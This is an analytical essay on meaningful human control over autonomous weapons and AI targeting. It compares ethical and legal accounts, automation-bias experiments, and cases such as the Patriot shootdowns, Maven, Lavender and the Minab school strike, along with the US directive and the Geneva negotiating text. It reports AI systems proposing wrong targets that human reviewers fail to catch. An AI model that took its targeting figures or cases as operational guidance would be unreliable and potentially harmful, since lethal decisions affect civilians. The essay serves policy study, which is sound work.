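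In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems: A Primer* (2015), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre started from how people already use weapons and warned against a standard so strict that many ordinary weapons would fail it. Bomber crews in the Second World War often had a poor idea of where their bombs would land, and nobody can recall an artillery shell after firing it. Horowitz and Scharre's account of meaningful human control has three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful; and designers, testers and trainers have made effective control possible.

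The main difference from Article 36 is that Horowitz and Scharre do not require anyone to be able to stop the weapon after launch. A homing missile can therefore meet their standard, and so can a mine if the person who lays it knows the traffic well enough. The commander with the tanks in the valley also meets it. The Ukrainian test does badly for other reasons. The unit made a conscious decision, but it would have needed to know that the area held no civilians, no wounded or surrendering Russians and none of its own advancing troops. No public account mentions such knowledge. Because the attack was itself the test, the operators could hardly have relied on earlier combat experience with this mode.

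Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a philosophical account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control their actions when these come from their own capacity to respond to reasons. The account has two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The whole system, including its human members, responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment.
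- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using it understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

Suppose a tank crew climbs out and raises a white flag, which is a decisive reason not to attack. If a drone would attack anyway and nobody is watching who could call it off, the system fails the tracking condition. The operator who approves red boxes does not understand what the software is doing, so her system probably fails the tracing condition unless someone else in it does understand. Adding a person therefore does not always add control, and a machine acting alone could in principle be under control if it responded to the right reasons.

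A mine fails the tracking condition because it explodes even if a ship has surrendered or is carrying refugees. But the officer who laid it may satisfy the tracing condition. A Phalanx does better on tracking because its task is so narrow, but it can still fail to make a distinction as simple as that between a missile and a decoy, as it did with the strips of metal in 1991.

The Zaporizhzhia drone raises a difficulty for this account about whose reasons count. If its operators wanted to burn a civilian petrol station, software that recognised propane tanks served their reasons well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean *moral* reasons, so the drone fails their test. But then "control" partly means acting rightly, which makes it awkward to say that an army was fully in control of an atrocity, even though prosecutors usually want to establish that it was.

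In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof argued that the debate focuses too much on one operator and one weapon at the moment of attack, when armed forces spread control over a long targeting process. In NATO's version, commanders set objectives, staff develop targets, specialists match weapons to them, a commander decides and assigns forces, crews plan and carry out the mission, and analysts assess the result. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may never see the building it hits, but lawyers, intelligence analysts and planners have studied the building for days, so it would be strange to conclude that nobody controlled the attack.

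Ekelhof's approach helps explain the Russian case. People chose the petrol station as the target, loaded the terrain images and decided which objects the software should learn to attack. The software chose the spot to hit within that target. In the Ukrainian test, people chose the area and the time, and the software did the rest. But her account shows where control lies, not how much is enough. A long process involving thirty people still provides poor control if each assumes that someone else has checked the target. Critical scholars add that describing current practice as control can help to legitimise that practice.

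The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) produced the most practical scheme. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), by Vincent Boulanin and colleagues, sorts measures for human control into three groups. Some restrict the weapon, by limiting its types of target and where and how long it operates, or by adding a mechanism that deactivates it. Others control the environment, for instance through warnings or a zone that keeps civilians out. The rest provide for people to supervise the weapon and step in when necessary.

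Area and duration matter so much because their effects multiply. Suppose civilian vehicles that the software could mistake for targets appear at a rate of one per 10 square kilometres per hour. A drone that searches 10 square kilometres for half an hour would encounter an average of 0.5 of them. One that searches 100 square kilometres for five hours would encounter an average of 50. Governments set limits of this kind long before computers existed. The Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine mines required unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving the layer's control.

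The next table applies the five accounts to the four cases. All five accounts predate the reports about the two drone attacks, and the verdicts on those attacks depend on the public descriptions being true.

| Account | Naval mine | Phalanx in automatic mode | Ukrainian drones | Russian drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Weak after weeks at sea | Largely passes | Fails: nobody could intervene | Fails: nobody could intervene |
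| Horowitz and Scharre | Can pass if the layer knows the traffic | Passes | Doubtful: too little testing and information | Fails if the station was a civilian object |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Fails on tracking | Passes within its narrow task | Fails on tracking | Fails on tracking, may pass on tracing |
| Ekelhof | Control lies in planning and placement | Control lies in design, rules and supervision | Control lies in the choice of area and time | Control lies in the choice of station and training data |
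| SIPRI–ICRC | Duration is too long | Tight limits and supervision | Short flight, but almost no limit on targets | Narrow limits around the wrong target |

The accounts agree on the gun and differ most on the mine. They differ because Horowitz and Scharre accept a well-informed decision at the start in place of later supervision, whereas Article 36 requires both. The SIPRI–ICRC scheme is the easiest to write into an order, since an officer can check a time limit more easily than a machine's responsiveness to moral reasons. But it must be combined with the laws of war, because a drone confined to one street for five minutes is under tight control even if its users have sent it to attack civilians.

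### Legal judgement

The most common argument for requiring human control comes from the laws of war. An attacker has to distinguish military targets from civilians, refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and take feasible precautions. These duties bind people, who must judge value and intention as well as recognise objects by their shape. A bridge's value to an army, for example, may disappear within days.

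Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, makes this argument from a soldier's experience in *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026). He writes that a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers interpret such a scene from its context and people's behaviour, while software compares pixels with learned patterns. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as the open ocean or high altitude.

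The best objection to requiring human approval of every shot is that, if the surroundings are simple enough, a commander can make the legal judgement in advance and the weapon only has to carry it out. Navies justify the automatic mode of the Phalanx this way. The argument for human control therefore supports requiring human judgement to be recent and well informed, but not requiring a person to approve every shot. On a crowded street, the two requirements may be the same in practice, because a judgement made ten minutes earlier is already out of date.

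Ramos's own story can also be used to argue against his position. In August 2009, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were closing in. He authorised his men to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the information, but that it should not have made the decision. An advocate of autonomy would ask why the decision should stay with Ramos when he got it wrong.

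### The responsibility gap

Ramos told his commander at once that it had been his decision and his responsibility. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that with a sufficiently autonomous weapon nobody could truthfully say this. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
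2. A sufficiently autonomous weapon chooses targets in ways that neither its programmers nor the commander can control or fully predict.
3. It is unfair to hold people responsible for what they could neither control nor predict, so the programmers and the commander are not responsible for these choices.
4. The weapon is not responsible either, because nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.
5. There is no other plausible candidate.
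6. Therefore nobody is responsible, and it is unjust to use the weapon.

Critics usually attack the third premise. A commander who releases an unpredictable weapon may not control each of its choices, but does control the decision to take the risk. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller make a related reply by comparing weapons to bridges. Engineers design a bridge to an agreed standard of safety. If it meets that standard and still collapses in an extraordinary flood, perhaps nobody is to blame, but building it was not unjust. Simpson and Müller argue that a weapon should be judged mainly by whether it distributes risk fairly, especially to civilians, and that regulators are responsible for setting the standard.

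This reply is strong, but it assumes that someone sets a standard and tests weapons against it. If an army deploys an untested weapon, the comparison with the bridge does not apply. In that case the commander is to blame for recklessness, so there is still no gap in responsibility.

Neither drone case fits Sparrow's second premise well. Kokhanovskyy predicted that everything in the area would die, so the unit could hardly have claimed that the deaths were a surprise. In Zaporizhzhia, people sent the drone to a petrol station. Proving a violation is the more immediate problem. Small Wars Journal notes that a weapon without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations harder to establish and easier to deny. The Ukrainian investigators could read the drone's code only because the Russians had not encrypted it.

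Sparrow's argument would apply more directly to weapons that continue to learn after deployment. In Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, Ayeza Areej imagines one that adapts to new battlefield data and then mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one. Responsibility could lie with the commander, the operator, the developer, the engineers who trained the model or the authority that certified it. With so many candidates, a court may convict nobody. Clearer rules about who is responsible for what could solve that problem, but they would not address Sparrow's claim that nobody deserves blame.

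### Predictability

Weapons that learn in use can also be hard to predict. Developers can test a fixed program against known situations and tell commanders where it fails. If the program changes in use, those test results no longer apply. An enemy could even use camouflage and decoys to influence what it learns. A person who cannot predict a weapon's behaviour cannot judge in advance whether an attack will be lawful, so on this view human control depends on predictability.

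But predictability is not enough for control, and achieving it may not require a person at the moment of attack. An old contact mine is predictable, since it explodes when something touches it, yet it is among the least discriminating weapons ever made. Soldiers are unpredictable too, particularly when frightened or exhausted. An armed force could also prevent its weapons from learning in the field, and could retest each new version. The argument is a good reason for strict rules on design and testing, whether a person or a machine makes the final choice.

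### Human dignity

Christof Heyns, then a United Nations expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 and afterwards that human dignity requires a decision to kill to come from a human being who can recognise what is at stake. A program that matches heat and movement with a stored profile does not recognise anything. According to Heyns, killing someone this way treats the victim as an object to process, which is wrong even if the victim is a lawful target and the program never makes a mistake.

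The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher objected in 2016 that the victims of autonomous weapons are no worse off than the victims of many other weapons. Gunners who shell a trench from 20 kilometres away do not consider each soldier in it as a person, and the soldiers' deaths are no more dignified than deaths caused by autonomous weapons. The dignity argument against autonomous weapons therefore seems to apply to artillery as well.

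A defender of the argument can answer that somebody ordered the shelling of that trench, whereas each person a drone in "Terminator mode" encounters dies as the result of a calculation. This answer is less convincing when a commander has sent the drone to a particular trench. The argument also hardly applies to a Phalanx, which fires at missiles. It is best understood as an objection to weapons that search for people, such as the Ukrainian quadcopters.

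### Whether machines would kill fewer people wrongly

The hardest challenge to all four arguments is that human control may lead to more deaths. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued since the 2000s that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can wait until it is fired on, and it does not act out of anger or revenge. Kramer reports a stronger version of this argument, that the law should one day *require* weapons to have AI, because an ordinary shell falls without any check on what it will hit.

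Suppose soldiers wrongly kill 10 people in every 100 attacks and autonomous weapons would wrongly kill 5. Requiring human control would then mean 5 more wrongful deaths per 100 attacks, and anyone who puts dignity or responsibility first would have to explain those deaths to the families. Some defenders of human control accept this, but most would dispute the comparison, with good reason. Nobody has published reliable error rates for autonomous weapons in combat. A fair comparison would also be with soldiers advised by the same software, the arrangement Ramos recommends, rather than soldiers without it.

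The total number of wrongful deaths matters as well as the rate. If cheap autonomous weapons halved the rate from 10 wrongful deaths per 100 attacks to 5, but led an army to carry out 300 attacks instead of 100, the army would wrongly kill 15 people instead of 10. A fault in a drone's program is also present in every drone that runs it, whereas one soldier's bad judgement usually affects only that soldier's actions.

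Arkin's argument also holds only if the people who deploy the weapon want to spare civilians. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* argues that the gravest danger comes from governments that deliberately use such weapons against civilians. Air-defence officials say Russia has tested its autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia on fuel pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, and on military recruitment centres. Residents there now have plastic sheeting propped at odd angles around the tanks to confuse the drones' image recognition. More accurate software would help the drones find the tanks despite the sheeting.

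## Whether people can exercise control in practice

The argument over whether machines would wrongly kill fewer people assumes that a person who approves attacks can tell a good target from a bad one. Experiments and recent wars give some evidence of how well people do this when software has proposed the target.

To make a real decision, a reviewer needs time, information, competence and the authority to refuse. Suppose software marks a warehouse as an ammunition store and an officer has ten minutes to check it. If she sees only the satellite image that the software used, another ten minutes will hardly help her. A week of drone video will help only if she knows what a delivery of ammunition looks like. If she concludes that the lorries in the video carry flour, she must be able to reject the target without her commander treating this as a failure to keep up.

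### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias, or trusting a machine over contrary evidence, leads to two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they act on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission when they overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

The opposite of automation bias is "algorithm aversion", in which people reject a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than their own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

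Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, ran the classic experiment on automation bias. Eighty students flew a basic flight simulator (Aviation Today 2000), and half of them had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. When it failed to report an event that was plainly visible on the instruments, the students who relied on it missed about 41 per cent of such events, while those who had only the instruments missed about 3 per cent. When it recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the instruments showed that it was wrong. Trained crews in real danger might do better.

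*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on a military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, either an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in testing.

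People with the least background in AI were slightly wary of it and changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people with some background and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

These rates include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance on advice more directly than they measure bias. The participants also had good reason to listen to an adviser, because they did little better than guessing in the practice rounds. On average they got 2.65 of the five rounds right, when guessing would have given them 2.5.

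In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took the same test. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had also attended university.

| Result | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
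| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The estimates in the third row adjust for factors including practice scores and background in AI, so the cadets' greater skill does not fully explain the difference. The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when it was not (4.6 per cent), while the matched public changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases.

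This is encouraging, but it does not show that military training reduces automation bias. West Point selects its students, the cadets volunteered for a little course credit, and they took the test three years after the public did. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove the cause. Their design also could not detect errors of omission, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice.

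The figures for rejected advice need more caution. Kahn and colleagues say this analysis covers only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. But the 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, which would give about 524 easier rounds with advice. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI already agreed. If so, a cadet whose first answer was right and who kept it would count as averse to algorithms, and true aversion could be much lower than 44 per cent.

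### The Patriot shootings

The Patriot, an American air-defence system, can identify and engage incoming missiles largely by itself. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew of two. SpaceNews reports that another battery locked on to an American F-16 two days later, and that a Patriot missile struck a US Navy aircraft the following week, killing the pilot.

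The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile aimed at radars. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reports that the battery's crew had 60 seconds to decide whether to fire. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* notes that the crew also lacked information because their communications equipment was still in transit. The British inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, and that their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. According to the inquiry, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited.

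Real targets were also rare. In the first 30 days of the war, Patriot batteries might have had to counter nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the system had misidentified one sortie in a thousand as a missile, it would have produced 41 false alarms alongside the nine real missiles.

Automation bias only partly explains the shootdowns. It means trusting a machine despite available evidence that contradicts it, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had little such evidence. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who led the US Army's work on operators' vigilance after the shootdowns, attributes them to a complex mix of human and machine failures. The case is strong evidence that giving people a veto achieves little if they have a minute to use it and no independent way to check the machine.

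### How Maven proposes a target

A decision-support system in a headquarters should give its users more time to think than a Patriot battery does, since they are rarely under attack themselves. The American Maven Smart System is the best-documented example of such a system. In February 2024 an official of Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said Maven had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria. Airwars describes this as the US military's first such public statement about individual strikes.

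Turning sensor data into an attack takes roughly six steps:

1. Satellites, drones, radar receivers and listening equipment collect data.
2. Image-recognition software marks objects that resemble, for example, missile launchers, and scores each match.
3. Maven combines these detections with other intelligence, including records of known sites, on a shared map.
4. Staff and software select possible targets and rank them.
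5. Maven suggests which unit should attack, with what munitions and from which direction.
6. People approve the targets, and planners turn them into orders for aircrews and other units.

The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, described the combined map and the suggested attacks at a conference in March 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Defense One (2026) describes how planners turn the target database into a war plan and then into daily orders for air units.

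An officer at the end of this process sees a location, a label and a recommended attack. She can ask for another image if the label comes from a doubtful one, but a label from an old record may look like an established fact, and the screen may show nothing that would lead her to question it.

Maven's image recognition was fairly weak when the Pentagon last released figures. Air Force Times, citing data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven was about 60 per cent accurate, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. The software may have improved since then.

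Maven's main attraction is the labour it saves. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people using Maven in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Much of the old work was probably moving data between systems, which software can do just as well. But some of those people may also have noticed mistakes as they passed the data along.

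### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Journalists have described two Israeli systems used in Gaza since October 2023. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender identifies people. Yuval Abraham, writing in +972 Magazine in April 2024, cited six Israeli intelligence officers who said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to these officers, the army knew that about 10 per cent of the identifications were wrong, and reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a person, mainly to confirm that the target was male. If that error rate applied to a full list of 37,000, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked.

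Israel's military denied this account. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was simply a database, and that analysts had to check independently that each target was lawful.

The two accounts differ most about what the officers did with the output. A database that combines phone records, addresses and contacts can serve as a target list if reviewers only confirm what it shows. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later Washington Post reporting, think the claim that reviewers had only seconds was probably wrong. They believe the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

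That would mean the reviewers were not showing automation bias, but it would not make the identifications more accurate. If commanders knowingly accept a 10 per cent error rate, a careful reviewer may lack the authority to refuse a target that meets the official standard. Training reviewers better would not solve this, because the error comes from the commanders' policy.

### A thousand targets in a day

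The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Maven, with the help of Anthropic's language model Claude, suggested a similar number of targets on the first day. The number of suggestions that reviewers rejected would be a better guide to human control, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published it.

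CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that AI helped his staff process vast amounts of information quickly and that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. How much control that authority gave them depends partly on how much time they had for review.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. A single team could do little more than glance at each, but 20 teams working in parallel around the clock would have about 29 minutes per target. If 10 per cent of the proposed targets are wrong and the reviewers catch half of those, 50 wrong targets still pass in a day. To reduce this to five, the reviewers would have to catch 95 per cent of the errors.

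Better software would reduce the number of errors but might also make the reviewers less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who reported that people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. Suppose an improved system makes 20 wrong proposals in 1,000, and reviewers who rarely see an error catch 10 per cent of them. Eighteen wrong targets pass instead of 50, so fewer people die by mistake, but the reviewers now prevent only two errors a day. A government could truthfully claim that its attacks had become more accurate and that a person approved each one, even though human review had almost no effect on the outcome.

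The calculation assumes that all review happens on the day of the attack, which is probably wrong for many targets in Iran. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a list of fixed sites that the United States compiled over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers normally look at each target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Preparing a list in peacetime gives reviewers far more than 29 minutes per target, but the information may be years old by the time anyone uses it.

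### The school in Minab

The American target list included a site in Minab, in southern Iran, that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. One of the compound's buildings was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, according to the Pentagon's preliminary findings, and became the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school. An American strike on the first day of the war killed more than 150 people there, at least 123 of them children, as reported in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

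Bloomberg reconstructed the Pentagon's investigation from the accounts of officials familiar with it. Satellite images showed new walls, separate entrances and a playground at the site. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's account, writes that an analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the database still listed the site as military and that Maven recommended it as a target.

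The US military has not officially disclosed what role AI played. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that CENTCOM declined to comment in March because of the investigation. The Pentagon had still not published the results by 23 October. Bloomberg reported that investigators found three contributing causes: flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI. Until the Pentagon releases the report, outsiders cannot tell what the investigators meant by over-reliance or how much weight they gave it.

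Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blamed human analysts instead. They said AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets, whereas this was a fixed site on an old list. His article appeared in March, seven months before Bloomberg's account of the findings. Both rely largely on unnamed sources. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but that would not rule out over-reliance on AI, because automation bias affects the person who gives approval.

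Defense One argues that the strike shows that Maven works faster than people can validate its targets. Speed may have removed the last chance to catch the error, since a reviewer with a recent image and a few minutes might have noticed the playground. But the record had been wrong for about ten years, and the analyst's warning had been in the other system for nearly seven, so lack of information looks like the more basic failure. If the final reviewers saw only the database entry, they had no warning of a problem, a condition that leads to errors of omission.

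### Remedies and how well they work

People also make deadly targeting mistakes without Maven. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes two American strikes in Afghanistan. One hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the other killed ten civilians, including seven children, in 2021. If human analysts identify 84 per cent of objects correctly, they get 16 per cent wrong. Albergotti points out that an internet search could have revealed the school in Minab, so AI might have prevented that strike.

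These cases show that unaided review is a poor ideal, but they do not show that people do better with Maven. To test that, researchers would need to give the same proposed targets, including some schools and hospitals, to officers working with and without the system, then count the civilian sites each group approved and the military sites it rejected.

In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Two-person crews were as likely as individuals to make either kind, so requiring a second person to approve a target is a weaker safeguard than it seems. The training result is particularly worrying for cases like Minab, where the danger is what the system leaves out.

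Holding people accountable has not clearly worked either. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that imposing accountability on professional pilots in simulated flights had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming evidence that had not been there. An inquiry that relies on a reviewer's memory of checking a target could therefore reach the wrong conclusion even if the reviewer is honest.

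Interface design looks more promising. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the most effective designs made users think critically and verify the output independently, whereas simplistic explanations could increase misplaced trust. A targeting screen could hide the software's label until the officer had recorded what she saw in the image. Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment and in the West Point study also gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. A targeting officer usually starts from the software's proposal, so she may make more errors than the cadets did.

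After Minab, CENTCOM tightened its procedures and used AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*. Such software could compare every site on the target list with recent images each week, which no staff could do by hand. It would need sources other than the database it was checking, or it would only confirm the old record. Officers would also have to avoid treating the lack of a warning as proof that a site was military.

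The Tornado case gives some support to slower procedures, since waiting might have saved the crew, but none of these experiments tested a longer review of proposed targets. Delay matters more for a mobile missile launcher, which may drive away within half an hour, than for a building that has been on a list for ten years and will still be there tomorrow. An armed force could therefore require a recent image and a minimum review time for every fixed site without slowing its response to a launcher that is about to fire.

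## The rules states have written and refused on human control

An army can set a minimum time for reviewing targets and cancel that rule just as easily. The laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, like all weapons, but no treaty deals with them specifically. Governments have relied mostly on national policies while discussing common rules in Geneva for more than a decade. Much of that discussion has been about a few short phrases describing the human role.

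### The American directive

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is one of the most detailed public national policies on autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, but this description uses the January 2023 text. Its central rule requires designers to make sure that the people in charge of a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

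The US directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" sets no minimum level of judgment. A commander can exercise "judgment" before launch, whereas "control" would suggest some influence over the weapon afterwards. "The use of force" can refer to the decision to send a weapon into an area, not the choice of each target. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government said the full phrase does not require manual control of the weapon. The directive therefore permits a weapon that finds and attacks targets with nobody watching, as long as it passes the required reviews and its users obey the laws of war.

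Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. They check, among other things, that it will complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended and, if it can't, will stop or ask the operator for instructions. If the Pentagon later makes substantial changes to the algorithms, targets or operating environment, the weapon must go through both reviews again.

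Several kinds of weapon do not need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets an operator has selected;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at objects;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in the same way;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

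The Phalanx gun falls under the second exemption. The directive does not cover mines. Drones like the ten quadcopters that a Ukrainian unit reportedly released in "Terminator mode" would need both reviews, unless the deputy secretary waived them because of an urgent military need.

The second review applies to "fielding", which the Department of Defense defines as operational use rather than testing, exercises or experiments. The Ukrainian unit described its attack as a test. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants to test new systems in combat when possible, but the directive does not make clear whether a combat trial counts as an experiment or as operational use. Operational use is the more natural reading, since the people under attack face the same danger either way.

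### The wording of the Geneva text

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch negotiated "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. The group adopted the elements, which have no legal force, by consensus on 4 September 2026.

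The group first had to agree on a definition of the systems it was discussing. On the last day, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, in den Bosch explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A system meets the definition if the people planning the attack name only a class of targets and the system finds members of that class by itself, but not if the planners have picked out specific targets, such as a particular formation.

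Directive 3000.09 draws nearly the same line between a formation and a class, but its category of semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the Pentagon intends to use them. A drone that can attack by itself, but whose owner promises that an operator will always decide, could therefore count as semi-autonomous under the directive but autonomous under the Geneva definition.

For most of the negotiations, the draft described the human role as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". American diplomats objected in 2025 that the phrase was new, that existing law did not require it and that states interpreted it differently, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. According to the group's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, in den Bosch moved the phrase in the December 2025 draft from the section on existing law to the section on duties specific to autonomous weapons.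 In the final session he proposed "control and human judgment" instead, and delegates used that phrase when they described the adopted report.

In the new word order, "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, records the reasons. Israel's delegate said the old phrase encouraged people to think continuous human control was required, when a person might exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits or the decision to activate it. After Portugal said that control must be inherently human, Britain's delegate answered that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a state applies, and that human judgement is what the law requires. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*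 (2026) urged states to attach "human" to both nouns.

In the earlier example, a commander sends a drone into a valley, with its radio off, to attack only tanks. An opponent could argue under the old formula that no human controlled the drone after launch, but under the new one the commander supplied the judgement and the programmed limits supply the control. Greece accepted the change because the text still makes clear that people exercise the control. But they may do so "directly or indirectly", and Bangladesh's delegate warned that this wording could reduce the human role to something remote or procedural.

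Ireland proposed that people keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout the time a weapon is operating. Singapore's delegate objected that this is impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. The objection is sound for a missile-defence gun such as the Phalanx but weaker for a drone that searches a town for an hour, so negotiators could have addressed it with an exception for defence against missiles.

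The ICRC's position makes the dispute over word order less important. Its delegate said the laws of war require people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, by being able to anticipate, direct and limit them, but do not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. On this view, the drone in the valley may be lawful, and the main question is which practical measures are compulsory.

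The draft that Human Rights Watch commented on in early September listed four kinds of measure:

- oversight by a responsible chain of command that can assess whether an attack is legal;
- limits on scale, types of target, time, area and number of engagements;
- assurance that only a human can change the targets or the mission;
- the ability to deactivate the weapon.

The ICRC's delegate called these a minimum and noted that they set no figures, such as a maximum area or duration. Canada's delegate did not regard them as cumulative obligations. The adopted text also left out some earlier detail. A week after the adoption, France listed limits on a system changing its own mission among the points still missing, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. This omission is serious because a commander's judgement about one valley is of little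 use if the drone can decide to search the next.

### Prohibited and regulated weapons

France said the adopted elements keep the two-tier structure of the earlier drafts. The first tier prohibits weapons that nobody could use without breaking the laws of war, for example because users cannot limit their effects as the law requires. The second tier allows other autonomous weapons but regulates their use. People must apply the rules on distinguishing civilians, avoiding excessive harm and taking precautions, and the elements add provisions on control, reducing risks and accountability.

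The first tier adds less than the word "prohibition" suggests, since existing law already bans using a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. The December draft of CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) went a little further. It would also bar states from making, acquiring or transferring such weapons, apart from the few they need for training and developing countermeasures, so the rule would apply before anyone had been harmed.

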